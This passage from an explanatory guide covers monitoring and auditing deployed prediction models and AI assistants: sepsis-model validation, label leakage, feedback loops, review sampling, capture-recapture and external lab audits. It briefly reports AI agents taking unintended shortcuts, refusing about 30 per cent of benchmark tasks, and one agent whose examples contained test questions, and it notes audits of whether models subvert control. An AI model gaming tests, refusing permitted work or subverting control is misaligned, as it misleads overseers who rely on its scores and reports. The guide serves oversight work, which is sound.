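More data and finer slices don't help if the metric measures the wrong outcome. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to American hospitals, released a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67 per cent), although it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all stays. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group that stood to gain most from an alert.

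Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, so the model learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise and when. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition of little clinical value.

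Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) showed in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* how much the result depends on which predictions are counted. They studied 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 3,766 of which involved sepsis.

| Predictions included | AUC | Sensitivity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
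| Only those also made before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In 85 per cent of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. If such orders raise the model's risk score, the model can appear to predict sepsis when its score reflects a doctor's existing suspicion, a problem called label leakage. Earlier predictions also rest on less information, which may account for part of the decline in AUC. Even so, a hospital dashboard that calculated AUC from every prediction up to discharge would have shown 0.87 for a model that gave doctors almost no useful early warning.

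Other hospitals got different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports results from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the original model. Epic told the trade publication Becker's that other organisations had published evidence of benefits to patients (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*).

Epic has since replaced the model with a second version. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems that had each tuned it to their own patients (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, or 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The score threshold needed to catch 60 per cent of cases ranged from 14 to 37 between systems, so a hospital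 can't safely copy another's. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

The health-cost algorithm had a subtler problem, because it accurately predicted the outcome it was built to predict. Hospitals used it to choose patients for a programme that gave extra help to people with complex needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), compared its scores with the later costs and health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Black and White patients with the same score had similar costs. Among the 5 per cent of patients with the highest scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

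At the score that triggered automatic enrolment in a care programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. The algorithm used future cost as a measure of need, but Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. A dashboard that split accuracy by race would have looked reassuring, because predicted costs matched actual costs for both groups.

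Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect by replacing healthier White patients above the enrolment score with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically enrolled group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They also trained new models to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted active chronic conditions. The highest-risk group accounted for 16.5 per cent of all costs under the cost model and 12.1 per cent under the chronic-conditions model.

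The researchers found this because they had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and separate health records. A monitor that stores only the outcome used for training can't repeat their comparison. The lender could make the same mistake with its assistant by tracking only the share of conversations that end without a clerk. If borrowers find it harder to reach a clerk and give up, that share rises while the service gets worse. The lender would need to track a second outcome, such as whether the borrower's problem had been solved within a week.

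### When predictions change the outcomes

Even data on the right outcome can mislead if people act on the prediction before the outcome occurs. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors respond with fluids and drugs that keep the patient's blood pressure up, so the records show a false alarm and the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

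The lender's calls to borrowers at risk of missing a payment have the same effect. Suppose the model flags 1,000 of 10,000 borrowers. Without calls, 300 of the flagged borrowers and 180 of the other 9,000 would miss a payment. The calls reduce the 300 to 100.

| Measure | Without calls | Recorded after calls |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 300/1,000 = 30% | 100/1,000 = 10% |
| Sensitivity | 300/480 = 62.5% | 100/280 = 36% |
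| Unflagged borrowers who pay | 8,820/9,000 = 98% | 8,820/9,000 = 98% |

The model is the same in both columns, but a dashboard would show a collapse in precision and sensitivity. The model looks worse as the calls become more effective. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) reports a simulation in which raising the probability of treatment by 0.16 distorted measured sensitivity by about 40 per cent of its true value and precision by about 65 per cent.

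Their correction in effect adds the prevented cases back. If the lender estimates that each call lowers the chance of a missed payment by 20 percentage points, then 1,000 calls prevented about 200 missed payments. Corrected precision is (100 + 200)/1,000 = 30 per cent, and corrected sensitivity is (100 + 200)/(280 + 200) = 62.5 per cent. The result depends heavily on that estimate. An estimate of 10 points would give a precision of 20 per cent and a sensitivity of 53 per cent.

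To estimate the effect from ordinary records, an analyst must account for everything that influences both who gets treated and their outcomes, and no test can confirm that nothing was missed. The method also assumes that the model affects decisions only through its alerts and makes one yes-or-no prediction per case. Withholding some alerts at random avoids most of these assumptions, but Ansari and colleagues point out that this may put patients at risk once the tool is part of normal care. The risk is lower when a lender skips a few reminder calls.

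Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. In the study of Epic's second version, a patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert that prompted those orders could therefore help a patient meet the definition of sepsis, and the alert would then be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy. However, the rate of recorded sepsis stayed close to its historical level at all four systems, which suggests that the effect was small.

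*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) describes how interest rates can produce a similar illusion in lending. Suppose 10 per cent of a group of borrowers would default at the lender's ordinary rate, but the model puts their risk at 15 per cent. The lender charges them more, and the higher payments raise the default rate to 15 per cent, so the calibration chart shows a perfect match. If a new model then estimates 10 per cent and the lender lowers the interest rate, defaults fall, and the change looks like concept drift although the lender's own prices caused it. To find the original error, the lender would have to offer the ordinary rate to a random sample of these borrowers and compare their default rate with that of the rest.

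## Using manual review and audits to find what monitors miss

Users and outsiders found most of those failures by chance. An organisation can also look for failures by having people read individual cases. The conclusions they can draw depend on how many cases they read and how they chose them.

### How many cases to read

Suppose the lender's assistant tells a borrower about somebody else's account in one conversation in 1,000. If clerks read n conversations chosen at random, the chance that they see at least one such failure is:

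chance = 1 − (1 − failure rate)ⁿ

For a 95 per cent chance they need to read about 3,000. A good shortcut is to divide 3 by the failure rate.

| Failure rate | Cases needed if readers spot every failure | Cases needed if they spot 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 60 | 75 |
| 1 in 50 | 150 | 190 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 37,000 |

In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) did this calculation for transcripts, the records of an agent's attempts at test tasks. They assumed that human reviewers would spot 80 per cent of flaws. To rule out a flaw affecting 5 per cent of transcripts, the reviewers would need to read about 75 without finding it. A language model that spots only half of flaws would need to read about 120.

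The lender can also use the table to interpret a clean sample. If clerks read 3,000 conversations and find no disclosure, the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. If they read only 300 and find none, it could still be 1 in 100. A single failure proves that the problem exists but is weak evidence of how common it is. One failure in 3,000 conversations is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 540 to 1 in 120,000.

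All this assumes that the sample is drawn at random from all conversations, including those that ended in an error, and that failures are independent of one another. If a fault lasted for only one Tuesday afternoon, a sample of Wednesday's conversations can't contain it.

### Looking where failures are likely

At four minutes each, 3,000 conversations take 200 hours to read, but a filter can cut this a great deal. Suppose that in 400 of the week's 10,000 conversations the assistant opened more than one account, and that these 400 include eight of the week's ten disclosures. One in 50 of the filtered conversations then contains a disclosure, so clerks need to read only about 150 of them, which takes ten hours, to have roughly the same chance of finding one.

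In the other two disclosures, the assistant opened only one account, and it was the wrong one. The filter never selects such conversations, so clerks who read only what it selects won't see them, no matter how many weeks they continue.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests reading the transcripts of cases that barely passed or failed, runs that hit an error or a length limit, and tasks where an agent's repeated attempts scored very differently. It also suggests checking successes that took suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found an unintended shortcut. At the lender, the transcript of a refund completed in two steps when the procedure has five would be worth reading.

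### Combining random and targeted samples

The lender should read a random sample as well as a targeted one, and it can combine them with the same weighting as for the forged applications. Suppose its monitor flags 500 conversations a week as possible serious failures of any kind. Clerks read a random selection from the flagged conversations and another from the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
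|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 500 | 9,500 |
| Read by clerks | 150 | 380 |
| Failures found | 9 | 3 |
| Conversations that each one read stands for | 3.33 | 25 |
| Estimated failures | 30 | 75 |

The estimated total is 105 failures, or about 1 per cent of conversations. If the lender pooled the two samples, it would get 12 failures in 530 conversations, or 2.3 per cent. The clerks found three-quarters of their failures among the flagged conversations, but about 70 per cent of all failures are probably among the unflagged ones.

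The estimate is uncertain because it rests on only three unflagged failures. A sample of this size could contain three by chance if the true number among the 9,500 were anywhere from about 15 to 220. The lender can narrow that range by combining results from several weeks.

The lender can't weight complaints or cases a clerk picks on a hunch, but both are still good ways to discover kinds of failure nobody had thought of.

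### How much the monitor misses

A random review can also be used to estimate the monitor's sensitivity, the share of failures it flags. Suppose clerks read 4,000 randomly chosen conversations over ten weeks and find 40 failures, and the lender checks how many of those failures the monitor had flagged. If it flagged 12, its sensitivity is 12/40, or 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 18 to 45 per cent. To halve the width of that interval, the lender would need about 160 failures, and so about 16,000 conversations.

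The lender should split the result by type of failure. For example, the monitor might have caught 11 of 12 refunds made without an eligibility check but only one of 28 false promises. In that case, a better rule for detecting false promises would help far more than a lower threshold for every type of failure.

Reading only flagged cases can't show what share of problems a monitor misses. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a large comparison of AI agents, used a language model to search agents' logs for problems and checked a sample of the flagged logs by hand. This check measures precision, but a tool with perfect precision may still miss most problems.

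Clerks also have to grade each case before they see the monitor's result. In the final test by Mohl and colleagues, reviewers could see the automated scanners' findings. This probably helped them find flaws they would otherwise have missed, but it may also have made them more likely to agree with those findings.

### Estimating what two searches both missed

When failures are rare, the lender may not be able to afford a random sample large enough to contain 40 of them. Capture–recapture gives a rougher estimate from two separate searches. Biologists use it to count animals. They tag and release one catch, then see what share of a later catch has tags. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains that this share should roughly equal the share of the whole population caught the first time, if every animal is equally likely to be caught.

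Suppose clerks reading transcripts find 60 failures, and engineers searching the database on their own find 40, of which 12 are also on the clerks' list. The clerks therefore found 12 of the engineers' 40, or 30 per cent. If they also found 30 per cent of all failures, the total is:

60 × 40 / 12 = 200

The two searches found 88 different failures between them, so about 112 remain. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects for small counts:

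(60 + 1) × (40 + 1) / (12 + 1) − 1 ≈ 191

The 95 per cent interval is roughly 118 to 265. Software engineers have long used the method to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection, treating each inspector's list as one catch.

The estimate is usually too low, because failures that are easy for one search to find tend to be easy for the other. Suppose there are 200 failures, 100 obvious and 100 subtle. The clerks find half of the obvious ones and the engineers find 30 per cent, while each group finds 10 per cent of the subtle ones. The totals are still 60 and 40, but the expected overlap is 15 + 1 = 16, and the formula gives 60 × 40 / 16 = 150. The estimate also leaves out any kind of failure that neither search can find, such as failures in conversations missing from every log.

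Poor matching has the opposite effect. If three of the 12 shared failures appear under different case numbers in the two lists, the overlap falls to nine and the estimate rises to 267. The estimate also rises if the engineers skip cases the clerks have already dealt with.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method on a live system in which the true number of an agent's actions was known. The components that forwarded two of the logs were shut down and restarted during each run, so the logs actually lost records. A third source was the system's state at the end of the run, which shows the effects of many actions. The 95 per cent interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of integrity problems. Counting all of them as misses would lower the result to 269 of 300, or just under 90 per cent.

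Without the end-state record, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs, because the two forwarding components went down at the same time and their logs tended to lose the same actions. Smaller dependencies also made the interval unreliable in simulations on other recorded sessions. When the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the end state couldn't show, the interval contained the true number only 19 per cent of the time, though it was barely wider than before. Nobody could have detected the error from the estimate alone.

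The lender should therefore choose two searches that work as differently as possible, such as clerks reading transcripts and engineers comparing payments with the accounts. It should treat the result as a likely minimum.

### What reading transcripts has revealed

Mohl and colleagues describe a 2025 audit in which the UK government's AI Security Institute used automated analysis on 6,390 transcripts. One model had submitted a refusal instead of an answer on about 30 per cent of its tasks. If such a model scored 42 per cent overall, it would have solved 60 per cent of the tasks it attempted (42/70), so its low score would be partly evidence of unwillingness rather than inability.

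A score can also overstate an agent's ability. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* covered 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. After the researchers had finished evaluating one agent on TAU-bench, a test of customer-service agents, their log analysis showed that the agent's worked examples included real test questions. They removed the agent from their analysis.

Mohl and colleagues built scanners that found confirmed flaws in five widely used benchmarks, including some that reviewers reading at random would probably have missed. The scanners also missed some flaws, and their performance varied greatly between benchmarks. In another study that the paper summarises, an automated auditor found 83.3 per cent of known flaws without full transcripts and 91.7 per cent with them. The benefit was inconsistent on a second benchmark, which supplied only summaries of the transcripts. The lender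 should therefore give its reviewers the full trace of a conversation.

These are all benchmark runs, with defined goals and no privacy concerns. Live conversations are messier, and software may analyze them less accurately. The closest evidence from practice comes from medicine, where chart reviews by Tang and colleagues corrected inflated estimates of how many patients an algorithm had found.

### The limits of human reviewers

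People disagree about what counts as a failure, and a high agreement rate can hide this when failures are rare. Suppose two reviewers read the same 400 conversations and each marks 20 as faulty, but only ten conversations are marked by both. They agree on 380 of the 400, or 95 per cent, but on only ten of the 30 that at least one of them marked.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. If each clerk marked 5 per cent of conversations at random, they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 per cent of them. Kappa is the share of the remaining agreement that they achieved:

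kappa = (95 − 90.5) / (100 − 90.5) = 0.47

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Since kappa here is 0.47, the lender should have the clerks discuss the 20 disputed cases and then rewrite the guidelines. Mohl and colleagues had their reviewers settle ambiguous cases together and used a four-point scale that separated possible violations from clear ones.

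Some disagreements arise because one clerk overlooked a failure. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) discusses capture–recapture with two inspectors, which needs a record of who found each defect. If all the clerks' marks are correct, the formula gives an estimate of 20 × 20 / 10 = 40 failures, so the clerks together have missed at least ten.

Wrongly marking sound conversations as faulty matters just as much. If 1 per cent of conversations are faulty and a clerk wrongly marks 1 per cent of the sound ones, about half of the reported failures are mistakes and the estimated rate doubles. Reading every reported failure a second time removes most of these errors, and it takes little time because so few failures are reported.

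Reviewers also tire, and a clerk who reads a hundred sound conversations for every faulty one may well begin to skim. The lender can measure how many failures clerks miss by mixing in 20 old conversations with known failures, without marking them. If the clerks catch 16, their detection rate is about 80 per cent, and the lender should divide its estimated failure rate by 0.8. With only 20 test conversations, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 58 to 92 per cent, so the lender should combine several weeks of these results too.

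Some transcripts are too long for anyone to read. Mohl and colleagues note that a single benchmark task can take an agent 100 million tokens or more. Privacy also limits manual review. Random reading is more intrusive than following up complaints because it exposes borrowers who never asked anyone to look at their conversations. The lender can hide names and account numbers, but a clerk still needs some way to match the account to the borrower to judge whether the assistant opened the right one.

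Manual review also cannot detect a small fall in accuracy. At four minutes a case, clerks would need about 16,500 hours of reading per window to detect the quarter-point fall in the example of the misrouted Claude requests. With 400 cases a week, they would reliably notice only a fall of about seven points or more.

### Audits

The clerks work for the lender and follow its guidelines, so they share its assumptions about what can go wrong. Outside auditors are less likely to share them. An audit should address a question specific enough to answer with evidence, such as "In what share of September's refunds did the assistant skip the eligibility check?", rather than a vague one like "Is the assistant safe?"

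What auditors can find depends on their access. If a lender's engineers draw the audit sample from the monitor's log, the auditors can't find conversations that the log lost. The auditors should draw the sample from the payment system or another independent record. They also need to examine the monitoring itself. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether a company's monitors cover every deployment and how the company responds to worrying behaviour.

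Independence is harder to define. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving employee-like access to staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories, but it decides what falls into them.

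Under earlier, stricter terms, Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review of an internal report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it made no redactions.

Readers may be unable to check an audit's conclusions even when the auditor has the right to publish them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that these redactions had been made, and it did so.

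The public still learned something new from the audit. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic had publicly described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2", while METR calculated 1.97 for one indicator from the company's private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

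In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI announced its own programme with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards good results. The search includes failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed, and METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access.

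Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the other arrangements. They differ from METR's at Anthropic in several ways:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models | Whether models subvert control, and whether anyone would notice | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
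| Staff and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Material in predefined sensitive categories | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce takes no payment for the work. It will publicly report which access requests OpenAI declined, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

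Critics said this was not enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who have not been approved in advance.

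In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it has given METR. METR's public disagreement about the early-warning threshold is some evidence of independence, but it doesn't show what METR would do if a finding put its access at risk.

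Most of this work concerns unreleased models, but the lender can adopt the better audit terms from it. The lender's auditors should choose their own cases, report in full to the board, and record every request the lender refuses.

### A weekly plan

For the assistant's 10,000 conversations a week, the lender could combine the methods like this:

| When | Task | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | Send fixed test questions | 200 questions |
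| Daily | Compare replies with the database, and run the rules and the model judge | All conversations |
| Weekly | Read a random sample of flagged conversations | 150 |
| Weekly | Read a random sample of the others | 380 |
| Weekly | Read complaints, tool errors and odd cases | 50 |
| Weekly | Mix in old conversations with known failures | 20 |
| Weekly | Read every reported failure again, and some conversations that passed | About 65 |
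| Quarterly | Calculate the monitor's sensitivity for each type of failure | 13 weeks of results |
| Yearly | Have outsiders audit the system | Their own sample |

The weekly reading comes to about 665 conversations, or 44 hours at four minutes each, slightly more than one full-time job.

If the weekly sample of 380 unflagged conversations normally contains about three failures, the lender can investigate whenever it contains eight or more. That would happen by chance about once in 84 weeks. If the failure rate among unflagged conversations tripled, the sample would contain at least eight failures in about two weeks out of three. Some failures, such as telling a borrower about somebody else's debts, require immediate action regardless of the count.

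After a quarter at these rates, the clerks will have found about 117 failures among the flagged conversations and 39 among the others. Weighted as before, these represent 390 and 975 failures, so the monitor's sensitivity is about 29 per cent, with an interval of roughly 22 to 36 per cent.

The random sample will also slowly turn up failures that no filter selects. If neither the filter nor the monitor picks up the two disclosures a week in which the assistant opened only the wrong account, the clerks have about a 65 per cent chance of reading at least one in a quarter and a 98 per cent chance in a year. Once they have found one, an engineer can write a rule that checks in every conversation whether the account belongs to the borrower, so finding such cases no longer depends on chance.

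The yearly auditors could draw 400 conversations from the payment and telephone records and check that each appears in the monitor's log. They could also regrade 100 of the clerks' cases without seeing the original verdicts, and trace five past alarms from first alert to repair. Rao and colleagues list the best frequency for monitoring as an open question, so these intervals are only a starting point. If the auditors find a kind of failure that the clerks have been marking as sound, the lender should correct the guidelines and reread a sample of the old cases before relying on the year's estimates.
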